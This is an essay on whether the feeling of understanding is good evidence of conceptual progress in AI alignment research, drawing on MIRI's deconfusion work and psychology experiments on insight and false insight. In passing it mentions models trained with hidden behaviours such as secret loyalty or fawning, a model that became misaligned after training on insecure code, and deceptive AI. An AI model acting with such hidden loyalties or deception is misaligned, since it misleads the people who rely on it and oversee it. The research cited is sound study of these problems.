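# Mistaking the Feeling of Understanding for Conceptual Progress in AI Alignment

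## Deconfusion research and the feeling of understanding

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) holds very capable systems to a strict standard, which is to bring about everything their creators want and nothing else. Some researchers train models and measure how often the models misbehave. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of fawning on the user, and tested whether an automated investigator could find them with various sets of tools. Because the researchers had planted the behaviours, they could tell whether a tool had found one. Other researchers ask what a goal is, or what makes something an agent, and they have no known answers to check their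 work against.

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" for the framework that scientists in a mature field share. As Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* explains, alignment researchers broadly agree on which phenomena and problems they want to understand, but they don't share concepts, theories and methods for making progress on them. Even the usual statement of the field's aim is open to dispute. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) asks whether anyone can align AI to human values at all, given that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model and so the work could never be finished.

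In *2018 Update*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, Nate Soares (2018) gave an example of what it is like to lack a concept. Nobody needs to worry that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, will take over the world, however much computing power it gets. Intuitively, this is because AlphaGo reasons only about a Go board, so some dangers seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world. But it is unclear what reasoning about the real world involves. It can't require knowing the correct physics, because ancient humans managed without it. Perhaps it requires building small internal models of the whole of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard doesn't. Soares had no explanation and suspected that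 the questions themselves were confused.

### What deconfusion means

MIRI calls work on such puzzles deconfusion. Soares defined it as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The case for it is largely historical. People were once deeply confused about infinity and electromagnetism, until somebody found concepts that let everyone else reason about them. MIRI's staff compare building advanced AI without such concepts to aiming a rocket at the Moon before the invention of calculus.

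Rice and Manheim record two objections to the comparison. One is that experimental work on today's models also removes confusion, so abstract theory may not be the best route. The other, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is that deconfusion might produce only an imprecise theory, something like a good local analogy, which he doubts would help anyone build a safe system. Rice and Manheim call a theory imprecise if people can build at most one further level of abstraction on top of it, and precise if they can build at least two. Shah's objection has force even for someone who likes the research, because an analogy can feel as illuminating as a theory until somebody tries to build on it.

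The term has since spread beyond MIRI. *Deconfusion*, an index page on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish much of this work, gives both a narrow sense, the branch of research that MIRI described, and a broad one that covers any subject. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who came from theoretical computer science, took the broad view in *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (June 2021). For Shimi, deconfusion means reducing a confusing thing to ideas that people already understand better, with some application in mind, even if it is only curiosity. He doesn't count someone who only needs to read the textbook as confused.

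Shimi also listed forms that confusion takes:

- incoherence: a person says one thing now and the opposite later;
- too many threads: the intuitions about a concept are so varied that no common core is in sight;
- underdeterminacy: the intuitions cover only a tiny share of the cases the concept ought to cover;
- disagreement without a crux: two people argue and never find the point on which the argument turns;
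- a private motte-and-bailey: a person slides between a bold meaning of a word and a safe one, as a slippery debater would, without noticing;
- inadequate language: the available words seem to cut the subject up in the wrong places.

An observer could detect most of these symptoms from what a person says, even if the person doesn't feel confused. Shimi similarly says that people often notice their confusion only as a vague nagging, and that being able to state it crisply is already part of resolving it. The symptoms can also disappear while the confusion remains. Two researchers may stop disagreeing because they have adopted the same vocabulary, and a researcher who settles on one wrong meaning of a word will use it consistently from then on.

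To tell whether deconfusion has worked, Shimi proposes checking whether the new definition fits the intuitions people started with and whether it helps with the application. Fit is the weaker test, since a definition can fit a mistaken intuition. Usefulness is harder to fake, and Shimi applied that test to the essay itself. After a conversation with Soares, Shimi dropped its original title, "Deconfusing 'Deconfusion'", reasoning that the analysis had not yet made deconfusion any easier to do.

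### Feeling clear and being right

Successful deconfusion normally brings a feeling of understanding, the experience that something makes sense. People quite often have the same feeling when they haven't understood, and they may be unable to tell the two cases apart. Soares's essay gives examples of both understanding and not understanding, each with and without the feeling.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
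| Feels clear | Soares at 20, thinking about infinity with concepts that mathematicians had worked out | An argument from the 1990s: humans are Turing-complete, so nothing can be dangerously smarter than us |
| Feels unclear | Michael Faraday, whose largely correct intuitions about electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams | Soares at 10, wondering what happens on subtracting infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity" |

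Faraday's place in the table is a little uncertain because Soares describes what Faraday could not formalise, not how it felt. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed Faraday's intuitions in a few equations. Anyone strictly following the rule that only clear ideas deserve attention would have dismissed Faraday's notebooks.

The argument about Turing-completeness is a case of false clarity, a feeling of understanding without the understanding. A Turing-complete system can in principle carry out any computation, and people with enough pencils and paper can do that, so the premise is more or less true. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because Turing-completeness concerns what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory. Someone working through a chess program's calculations by hand would run out of time long before the first move. Yet the argument is short, contains a real theorem-like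 fact, and ends the discussion. People tend to treat a sense of clarity as a signal to stop inquiring, so someone who finds the argument satisfying has no obvious reason to go on. The puzzled ten-year-old is better off in this respect, because a child who is still confused will keep asking.

In a footnote about publishing papers, Soares mentions a further difficulty specific to deconfusion, which is that its results usually sound obviously true once somebody states them. Platitudes do too, so a reader who finds a new account of "agency" obviously true can't tell from that reaction whether it contains insight that took years to reach or very little.

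MIRI's record shows that sincere excitement, even when experienced researchers share it, can be a poor forecast of progress. In November 2018 Soares described a set of research directions begun the year before. He said that they kept opening up exciting lines of inquiry, that unexpected connections had appeared between separate strands, and that nobody involved expected the work to die soon. He acknowledged that outsiders would have to judge the progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations, and MIRI had decided to keep most new results private by default. Two years later MIRI (2020) reported Soares's verdict that the directions had "largely failed", meaning that the senior researchers no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) attributed the change to less concrete progress than expected. This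 doesn't prove that the insights of 2018 were false, since researchers can understand something correctly and still find that it leads nowhere useful.

### What real progress adds

Infinity is a useful example of what must accompany the feeling of understanding, because mathematicians no longer argue about this part of it. Georg Cantor compared infinite collections by matching their members. Two collections have the same size if each member of one can be matched with exactly one member of the other, with nothing left over. Suppose we add eight new objects to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can match the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, and each old number with the number eight above it. Nothing is left over, so eight plus infinity is infinity. The child's reasoning fails at subtraction. Removing all the numbers above eight from the whole numbers leaves eight numbers, but removing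 all the even numbers leaves infinitely many. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single answer, and the step that would have produced "8 equals 0" is illegitimate.

Someone who has grasped this can do things that the feeling of understanding alone would not allow. The same pairing method yields conclusions unrelated to the original puzzle, for example that there are no more fractions than whole numbers, but that there are more points on a line than whole numbers. It also rules out a specific step in reasoning that once looked harmless. People without Cantor's genius can learn it too. Soares, who claims no talent near Cantor's, understood it by the age of 20.

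As a working definition, a clarification is real progress to the extent that people who have it can draw new inferences, name claims that it excludes, and transfer it, which means using it on cases, or passing it to people, that played no part in producing it. All of these come in degrees, and early work may have little to show. Soares's favourite example from MIRI is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. By his account, nobody could previously write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle, so the method gave researchers a new ability. There was less transfer. Soares conceded that machine learning researchers had no use for the method, and answered that they weren't supposed to, because its purpose was deconfusion. That answer is reasonable, but it removes one of the few ways an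 outsider could have told real progress from the feeling of understanding.

### Why conceptual research corrects a misleading feeling so weakly

False clarity occurs in every field, but fields differ in what happens next. To compare them, it helps to sort research by how people evaluate it, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025).

In "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a clearly defined quantity, such as a model's error in predicting internet text or how often it flatters users. In normal science the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was good and whether its interpretation fits the other data, but experiments and formal methods constrain the answers. Carlsmith puts mathematics in this category, along with much of alignment, including experiments in which researchers trained a model on insecure code and found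 that it became broadly misaligned. People judge conceptual research mainly by argument, because neither experiment nor proof settles it. Philosophy and futurism are the standard examples. In alignment, Carlsmith lists early arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, attempts to formalise agency, and the logical induction work.

Logical induction is presumably on the list, despite its proofs, because a proof can establish what follows from a definition but not whether the definition captures what people meant by good reasoning. Carlsmith's division also doesn't depend on how much deep thought goes into the work. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because predictions and mathematics were available to test it. An idea's classification can also change over time. Some ideas about deceptive AI began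 as pure argument and became testable once the models were good enough.

Suppose a researcher has a satisfying idea that happens to be wrong. If the idea is a way to reduce flattery in models, the researcher can try it and quickly see that the rate of flattery hasn't changed. If it is a hypothesis about why models flatter, correction takes longer and leaves room for excuses, but an experiment eventually contradicts it. If it is an account of what agency is, the researcher can think about it more and ask colleagues to do the same, but this thinking draws on the same intuitions that made the idea attractive. Carlsmith allows that such thinking provides some signal, but cites persistent disagreement in philosophy and politics as a sign that the signal is weak. The lack of clear feedback also affects the field as a whole. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* describes researchers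 who, without agreed measures, argue about which approaches are working and defer to a small group of thought leaders.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay called the threefold division a distraction because all that matters is whether progress is easy or hard to verify. The commenter argued that the best scientists often see the truth early, from hints and a sense of what is plausible, and that accumulating evidence later forces everyone else to agree. Bad philosophical ideas survive, on this view, because no comparable evidence forces people to give them up. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but replied that we still need to know what makes something easy to verify, and that experiment and formal methods are among the main things that do. Both points seem right, though the commenter's is more practical for someone assessing a particular idea. Some parts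 of a conceptual proposal can be easier to verify than others, and they can be judged separately.

Another commenter raised a harder problem with an example from biology. Some published figures for how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed are about one millisecond, and others are about ten. Repeating the experiments would only reproduce both numbers. The commenter thought one group of researchers had measured something else, apparently the time the chemical takes to clear the gap between cells, and had assumed without saying so that this was the same thing. Carlsmith answered that this explanation can be tested once someone proposes it. The commenter agreed that people can usually verify a flaw when someone points it out, but asked how anyone verifies a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith regarded this as a difficulty for every science. It is a particular problem for a feeling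 of understanding, which amounts to a report that nothing is missing.

The checks below start with how much the feeling of understanding counts as evidence. Next are checks a person can do alone, which are writing the explanation out, separating its elegance from its content, and unpacking its technical terms. The agreement of colleagues and trials on cases with known answers follow. Ideas developed with AI assistants come last because they make several of the earlier checks harder to rely on at once.

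## How much the feeling of insight counts as evidence

Psychologists have especially closely studied one form of the feeling of understanding, which they call insight or the aha experience. An answer arrives suddenly and seems certain, usually with some pleasure. People can also come to feel clear about a subject gradually, over months of reading, and insight doesn't include that feeling. But psychologists can produce insight in a laboratory and then check whether the answer was right. Insight also occurs when people learn concepts. *Now I Get It!* describes an experiment in which 61% of participants reported such moments while learning a new mathematical concept.

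### Insight on puzzles

The evidence for trusting insight comes mainly from puzzles. In 2016 the psychologist Carola Salvi and colleagues published four experiments, each using a different type of puzzle. In one word puzzle, described in Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, participants saw "crab", "pine" and "sauce" and had to find a word that forms a compound with each of them ("apple"). In the visual puzzles, they had to name the object in a scrambled picture. Each experiment had 50 to 180 puzzles, with 15 or 16 seconds for each. Participants pressed a button as soon as they thought they had the solution, gave it, and then reported whether it had come through insight or analysis, meaning deliberate, step-by-step thought. On the word puzzles, 94% of the insight answers were right, compared with 78% of the analytic ones. On the visual puzzles, the figures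 were 78% and 42%.

The word-puzzle experiment had only 38 participants, according to Scientific American's *Can You Trust a Eureka Moment?*, but insight answers were also more accurate in larger samples. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* tested more than 400 people on three types of puzzle. On three-word puzzles like Salvi's, 63% of insight answers were right, compared with 38% of analytic answers. On the hardest type, insight answers were right twice as often as analytic ones (38% compared with 19%), but most were still wrong.

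*Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* sets out an explanation from Salvi and Amory Danek, another psychologist of insight. An insight comes all at once, after unconscious processing has finished, so a person has either the complete answer or nothing. Someone working step by step always has a partial answer and can blurt it out when time is running short. The timing data fit this. In word puzzles, 34% of the answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of the quicker ones, and most of the late errors came from analysis. If this explanation is right, some of insight's advantage comes from analysis being rushed, and a researcher who can spend a month on a problem should expect a smaller advantage.

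Danek and Salvi (2020), in *Moment of truth*, argued from results like these that Archimedes' kind of enthusiasm is justified, because ideas that arrive with an aha are more likely to be correct. Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues, in *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, replied that the correlation is real but partly a result of how the test problems were designed. Psychologists had long designed "insight problems" so that people would have an aha when they solved them correctly, and a puzzle that failed to produce the correlation would not have counted as an insight problem. Webb and colleagues compared the general claim to saying that safety is a characteristic of cars, without asking which car or which road.

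Later work supports some of that caution. According to *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* (September 2026), the link between insight and accuracy varies from task to task and comes mostly from verbal puzzles, though it sometimes appears on plain logic problems. People also report an aha when they fail to solve a problem and then see the answer. Anyone reading another researcher's clarification is in that position, so their aha may come from relief at getting any answer.

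### Making a claim feel true

The feeling of insight may itself change what people believe, which would make it risky to rely on. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested this by giving 300 people an aha moment about one thing and asking them to judge another. As Warren (2019) describes in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*, participants read 26 statements, half of them false, each with one word scrambled. One true statement was that honeybees kill more people each year than all poisonous snakes combined, and one false statement was that the Cocos Islands belong to Indonesia. Participants had 20 seconds to unscramble the word before seeing the solution. They then reported whether they had experienced an aha moment and judged how true the statement was.

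Participants solved about 60% of the anagrams and had an aha moment on 39% of the trials. Solving the anagram made a statement seem truer, even though the spelling of a word is no evidence about, for example, who governs the Cocos Islands. An aha moment made the statement seem truer still. Both effects occurred whether or not the statement was true. The effect of solving with an aha moment was fairly large, at 0.63 standard deviations.

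Trivia is very different from philosophy, so Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, repeated the experiment with 15 claims that nobody can readily prove or refute, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled. They recruited 3,000 people in two equal samples, the second to replicate the first, and analysed data from 2,489. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), people in the first sample rated claims 7.21 on average when they had an aha moment and 6.35 when they didn't. The averages in the second sample were 7.34 and 6.52. The difference remained when the researchers counted only correctly solved anagrams, so it wasn't merely an effect of solving them. It was modest, though, at a little under one point on the 12-point scale.

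This first experiment has two problems. The researchers excluded far more people from the group that solved anagrams than from the comparison group that only read the claims, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Participants also reported the aha after they had rated the claim, so a claim that seemed true might have led them to remember an aha. A second experiment, which recruited 1,564 people and analysed 676, partly addressed both problems. The researchers added hints to even out the difficulty, and made some participants wait ten seconds between solving the anagram and seeing the claim. Without the wait, an aha raised the average rating from 6.60 to 7.54. After the wait, the ratings were 6.02 and 6.20, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among correctly solved anagrams alone, the contrast between waiting and not waiting was not statistically significant, so the evidence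 that timing matters is weaker than the evidence for the basic effect.

*The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* (May 2026) reports a related result about memory. In its experiment, 64 people judged whether they had seen certain words earlier, and before each judgement they either solved an unrelated anagram or copied out a word. They said "yes" 65% of the time after an anagram that gave them an aha moment, and 56% of the time after either an anagram that didn't or copying. This is further evidence that the feeling can carry over to whatever the person judges next, though it isn't a direct replication, because the participants judged familiarity rather than truth.

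In all these experiments, the insight was sound but people applied it to the wrong thing. A false insight, a sudden aha attached to a wrong answer, is closer to what worries a conceptual researcher. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to produce them. The 150 students in the study read ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", then tried to solve four anagrams, one of which was a trap. Its letters spelled "endanger", but the researchers had arranged them to look as much as possible like "gardener". People reported an aha for a wrong answer on 37% of the traps, compared with 7% to 9% of the other anagrams.

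A second experiment, with another 150 people, tested the two factors separately. When the word list and the look of the anagram both suggested the wrong word, people had false insights on 24% of the traps, compared with 12% for the list alone, 7% for the look alone, and 9% for neither. Only the combination made a clear difference. Both factors are also present when a researcher spends months reading about agents and then meets a system that resembles one because it behaves a little as though it had goals. Nobody has tested whether the combination leads to false insights there too.

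On average, false insights felt only slightly weaker than correct ones. Participants in the first experiment rated the strength of their false insights at 5.81 out of 10 and their correct ones at 6.12. With a gap that small, nobody could tell whether a single idea was correct from how strong the feeling was.

Knowing about the trick doesn't help much either. Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023), in *The illusion of insight*, gave the same kind of task to 255 people and warned some of them. A simple warning had no effect, and a detailed explanation of how the anagrams would deceive them reduced false insights only slightly. Those participants got the explanation shortly before the task, so a researcher who has merely read that insight can mislead should probably expect even less protection.

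### From puzzles to open problems

A puzzle of Salvi's type has one right answer, and anyone can check a proposed answer immediately. For "crab", "pine" and "sauce", it's easy to see that "apple" goes with all three words and "tree" doesn't. Insights on such puzzles may be accurate partly because solvers can make this check almost without noticing. There is no similarly quick check for an account of what agency is.

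Until recently there was little evidence on how much this matters. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations in the same people. One hundred participants solved three-word puzzles and thought of five unusual uses for each of a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After every answer, they rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10. The puzzle answers were either right or wrong, while two judges rated how creative each use was.

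On the puzzles, the strength of insight followed accuracy quite well, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 within each person, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On the open-ended task, its correlation with the judges' ratings was 0.16. The feeling was still some evidence of a good idea, but people gave it too much weight. For each extra point of insight, they rated their own idea 0.27 points higher on a five-point scale, while the judges rated it only 0.08 points higher. McGuinness and colleagues acknowledge that judges are a less exact standard than an answer key. But the two judges agreed fairly well with each other, so random error in their ratings can explain only a little of the gap.

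The same article reanalyses diaries that 53 professional writers and 45 physicists kept for two weeks. Each evening they recorded their most creative idea, whether it came with an aha, and how creative it seemed on a seven-point scale. Six months later they rated the ideas again. The writers first rated their aha ideas 1.12 points higher than their other ideas, but after six months the gap had fallen to 0.26. The physicists' gap fell only from 0.82 to 0.65.

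The writers are a safer comparison for conceptual alignment researchers than the physicists are. Although the physicists came from an institute for theoretical physics and presumably worked with ideas and equations more than with apparatus, physicists have mathematics and data that can show an idea to be wrong within six months. Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research excludes work with that kind of check. The comparison with writers is still imperfect, because the participants recorded in their diaries how creative they thought their own ideas were, and a creative idea can be false.

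Both this study and the ten-second wait in the worldview experiment give a reason to put an idea aside and judge it again later. Ten seconds was enough to separate a stray feeling from an unrelated claim, but a researcher's feeling about their own theory returns whenever they think about it. The writers in this study judged their ideas again after six months, by which time they had presumably tried to use some of them. It helps to write down an idea and a rating on the day it occurs, since it's easy to forget how convincing a discarded idea once was.

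### What the feeling does to the odds

How much a feeling of insight should raise someone's confidence in an idea depends on how often the feeling accompanies right ideas, how often it accompanies wrong ones, and how common right ideas are to begin with. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, combines the three. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for conceptual research.

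Suppose a researcher has 1,000 ideas about a hard conceptual question over a career, and 100 of them are right. If a feeling of insight comes with 90% of the right ideas and 5% of the wrong ones, the researcher has it about 90 right ideas and 45 wrong ones. About 67% of the ideas that come with the feeling are then right, compared with 10% of all the ideas, so with these numbers the feeling is excellent evidence.

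Now suppose the feeling accompanies 45% of the wrong ideas. That makes 405 wrong ideas that feel right, so only 90 of the 495 ideas that feel right are right, or about 18%. In both cases, nine in ten right ideas come with an aha, so the researcher couldn't tell the cases apart by thinking back over the successes. The cases differ only in how often wrong ideas feel right, and people tend to forget their wrong ideas. Salvi made a similar point about the history of science, where people tell the stories of insights that worked and neglect the ones that didn't.

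Changing the starting chance matters just as much.

| Share of wrong ideas that feel right | Chance that an idea that feels right is right, if 10% of all ideas are right | The same, if 50% of all ideas are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 95% |
| 15% | 40% | 86% |
| 45% | 18% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |

Psychologists tend to choose puzzles that people solve about half the time, as Laukkonen and colleagues did with their anagrams for the worldview claims, so puzzle results belong near the right-hand column. Conceptual problems belong further to the left, where the feeling is much less trustworthy even if it distinguishes right ideas from wrong ones just as well. For this reason alone, an accuracy rate such as 94% can't be carried over to another subject.

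The 45% figure is plausible. In Grimmer and colleagues' first experiment on false insights, participants solved about 15% of the trap anagrams and had false insights on 37%, so roughly 44% of their failures came with an aha. The same calculation gives about 15% for anagrams of randomly chosen words. To choose between these figures, we would need to know whether conceptual alignment problems are more like the traps or the random words. Problems that have misled many able people for a long time may well be more like the traps.

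In the last row, wrong ideas feel right as often as right ones do, so the feeling carries no information. Someone who suspects they are in this situation could look through old notes for ideas that seemed clear a year or more ago and check what fraction they would still defend. That fraction directly estimates the figure in the body of the table, without guessing the rates behind it. Because a person may go on defending a wrong idea for years, it is a rough upper limit. If only a quarter of last year's clear ideas have survived their author's own scrutiny, this year's clear idea probably deserves no more than 25% confidence.

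The feeling also adds little evidence when it recurs. If an idea still feels clear to a researcher the next morning, the cause is probably whatever produced the feeling the day before, whether that was a good reason or a bad one.

### Whether to use the feeling at all

The philosopher J. D. Trout thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling of insight. According to Nguyen's *The seductions of clarity*, Trout argues that this feeling is too open to bias to be of much use in science. Scientists want good explanations, he argues, and they can recognise one better by checking whether their model predicts well and passes tests.

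That is sound advice when predictions are available. In conceptual research they often aren't, at least at first, and a researcher who followed Trout strictly would have no way to tell a promising account of agency from a hopeless one. Trout could fairly reply that an account that makes no predictions hasn't explained anything, so there is nothing to accept yet. But the researcher still has to decide whether to keep developing the account.

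The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when they have thought enough about a question. This habit is reasonable, because nobody has time to examine every question thoroughly. But if a false account feels clear without providing understanding, people will stop inquiring before they find its flaws.

Nguyen then argues that a system of thought can provide the experience of understanding without being true. When people really understand something, scattered facts fall into place, and afterwards they can easily classify new cases, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on. Nguyen's examples of systems that can imitate this experience include conspiracy theories, in which a single hidden plot explains almost any event within seconds. One believer in a flat Earth told an interviewer that the universe was "now more manageable".

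Nguyen mostly discusses manipulators, who can design a system to be appealing because they don't care whether it is accurate, but adds that the same danger can arise without anybody intending it. Conceptual alignment research seems open to this unintended version. If several sincere researchers offer accounts of agency, and no experiment can yet decide between them, readers may well prefer the account that makes new cases easiest to classify. Nguyen also contrasts bridges, which fall down when the theory is wrong, with morality, where errors don't show so plainly. Conceptual alignment research resembles morality in this respect, which makes the feeling of insight harder to correct, because people can learn to distrust a feeling that keeps misleading them only if they find out that it has.

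The argument also casts doubt on two of the earlier marks of real progress, new inferences and transfer. Followers of a conspiracy theory often draw new inferences from it and can easily teach it to others, but they struggle to name an event that would count against it. The ability to say what a clarification excludes should therefore count for more than the ability to apply it widely, since an idea that applies to everything will feel the most powerful.

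Nguyen presents all this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The anagram experiments support one part of it by showing that an aha moment makes people rate a claim as truer. They didn't measure whether people then investigate less.

Nguyen disagrees with Trout only in part. Nguyen objects that Trout's advice suits beings with unlimited time, but concedes that it may be the right ideal for long projects that communities carry on over generations, including science and philosophy. So a field should look at tests when deciding what to believe, though a person deciding whether to spend another hour on something will inevitably use cruder signals. In deconfusion research, one person often makes both decisions and nothing forces them to keep the two separate, so a researcher who stops for the day because a question seems clear can end up treating it as settled by the following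 week.

The philosopher Stephen Grimm sides with Trout against Linda Zagzebski, who holds that people always know when they understand something. But Grimm has also argued that the feeling of understanding can be reliable if the person's background beliefs are mostly accurate. Psychologists who study insight have reached a similar view. They think an aha reflects how well a new idea fits with what a person already believes, so it is a good guide when those beliefs are sound. Grimmer and colleagues produced false insights by manipulating what was in people's minds beforehand.

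Grimm's condition is reasonable, and it explains why an experienced chemist's hunches about chemistry are worth hearing, but it is hard to meet in alignment. The field is pre-paradigmatic, and researchers largely disagree about the background beliefs themselves, such as what goals are or whether an advanced system would have them. When two researchers hold opposite assumptions, at least one of them is wrong. Each can still have a feeling of insight that accurately reflects how well an idea fits their assumptions, so we can't use the feeling to tell whose assumptions are wrong.

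Henk de Regt considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Other people can test for this ability. De Regt and Grimm both count skill in using an idea as part of understanding it, while the philosopher Michael Strevens thinks the skill normally follows from understanding but isn't part of it. On either view, someone who feels they understand an account of agency should be able to say what it implies for a thermostat, a company or a chess program, and someone who can't has reason to doubt the feeling. People often overrate this ability until they try to use it, so the next check is to write the explanation out.

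### Deciding what to work on

The feeling might still help researchers decide which ideas to work on. In the 1970s the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it to see what comes of it. Scientists can reasonably pursue a theory they don't accept, and every new theory needs somebody to do so, because at the start it has solved fewer problems than its older rivals.

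In the illustrative numbers, even when 45% of wrong ideas feel right, a researcher who works only on ideas that feel right has an 18% chance of success with each, compared with 10% for ideas picked at random. An 18% chance is far too low to justify believing an idea, but the feeling is still useful for choosing what to work on next month because following it nearly doubles the chance of success. Pursuing a wrong idea also does less harm than accepting it, since a researcher who pursues it loses a month, while one who accepts it may base other work, or a safety plan, on it.

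McGuinness and colleagues suggest that the feeling of insight may be useful because it makes ideas seem better than they are. New ideas need sustained work before anyone can tell whether they are good, and overconfidence may keep people working until then. The writers and physicists felt more inspired on days when they had an aha moment, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. But feeling inspired could equally lead to more aha moments. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so the suggestion remains a guess.

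Laudan would not have accepted the feeling of insight as sufficient reason even to pursue an idea. He judged a line of research by how fast it had been solving problems compared with its rivals. That standard is stricter than excitement, and better where there is any record to apply it to. A new conceptual idea has no record, so for a short period the feeling is one of the few things to go on. But researchers who all follow it will crowd into ideas that are pleasant to think about and neglect untidy ones. A group might therefore want a few members working on ideas that seem important but still feel confusing.

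MIRI's 2017 research directions are a fair example of pursuing work that feels promising. Soares's excitement about them in 2018 was a reason to continue, and the disappointing verdict in 2020 doesn't make it a bad reason. It would have been worse to treat the same excitement in 2020 as evidence that the work was succeeding.

The shift from pursuing an idea to accepting it is easy to miss because it can happen without any decision. After a year of working within a framework, a researcher may have stopped adding "if this is right" to every sentence, and colleagues may have begun to cite the framework as an established result. One way to prevent this is to write down at the start what the idea should have achieved by a certain date, such as a question it should answer or a mistake it should help people avoid. The researcher's excitement can be a reason to begin the work, but it shouldn't count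 when judging whether the idea has met that goal.

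## Writing out the explanation to find the gaps

An easy way to test a feeling of understanding is to write the explanation down. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrate how well they can explain the workings of everyday things until they try. They named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

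Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to rate their own understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 7 means having something like a complete blueprint in one's head, and a 1 means having only a vague image. *Understanding, fast and shallow* says that participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation. Petri Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009) adds that they rated their initial knowledge again after each of these stages.

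A vague explanation can go unchallenged until somebody asks about the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, used the same procedure with a hand-operated air pump and asked how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber. "It sucks the air in" only restates the question. A proper answer is that pulling the handle enlarges the space inside, which lowers the pressure there, so the outside air pushes in through a valve.

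Ratings fell strongly at each stage across several studies, Ylikoski reports, and the participants were often shocked by their own ignorance.

Rozenblit and Keil also tried the method on other kinds of knowledge. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, people overrated their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals, and stories, such as film plots, much less than their knowledge of devices, and the effect was absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta. Ordinary overconfidence should affect all these subjects, so it isn't the only cause of the drop for devices. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) offers further evidence that the illusion is separate from general overconfidence. Its three studies, with 607 people, again found the illusion for devices. Feelings of power made people more overconfident in general but had little effect on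 the illusion.

### Why people overrate their explanations

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, which Ylikoski summarises. One is that people credit themselves with knowledge that is really in the object. Someone looking at a bicycle can see that the chain joins the pedals to the back wheel, but may not notice that they couldn't draw this from memory. An abstract concept has no visible parts, but a familiar diagram or essay might have the same effect on a researcher who always has it open while thinking about the concept.

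People also confuse levels of explanation. A person learns that brakes stop a car, feels some insight, and assumes they also understand the brake lines and pads. Everyday language makes this confusion easier. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. People may therefore answer a question about a thing's mechanism by drawing on what they know about using it.

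A further cause is that explanations have no obvious end. People can check whether they know the capital of Portugal by trying to recall it, but they have no such test for whether they understand a lock, because they don't know in advance what a complete explanation would contain. Finally, people rarely explain things in full, so they have little experience of trying and failing to do so.

In conceptual research, the most serious cause of a false feeling of understanding is probably the lack of a clear point at which an explanation is complete. A participant who has explained how a zip works can read a finished account and see what they left out, but nobody has a finished account of agency to check an explanation against.

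### Three complications

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that part of the illusion came from the wording of the first question. Rozenblit and Keil had asked people how well they understood each device, without saying what kind of understanding they meant. If people rated their knowledge of what a zip does and then had to explain how it works, their ratings would fall even if both ratings were honest. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz therefore asked some of their 83 students to rate their knowledge of the physical workings from the start, which reduced the drop by about 0.6 standard deviations. The illusion disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zip. The study was small and tested only two devices, but the instructions had a significant effect on each device separately.

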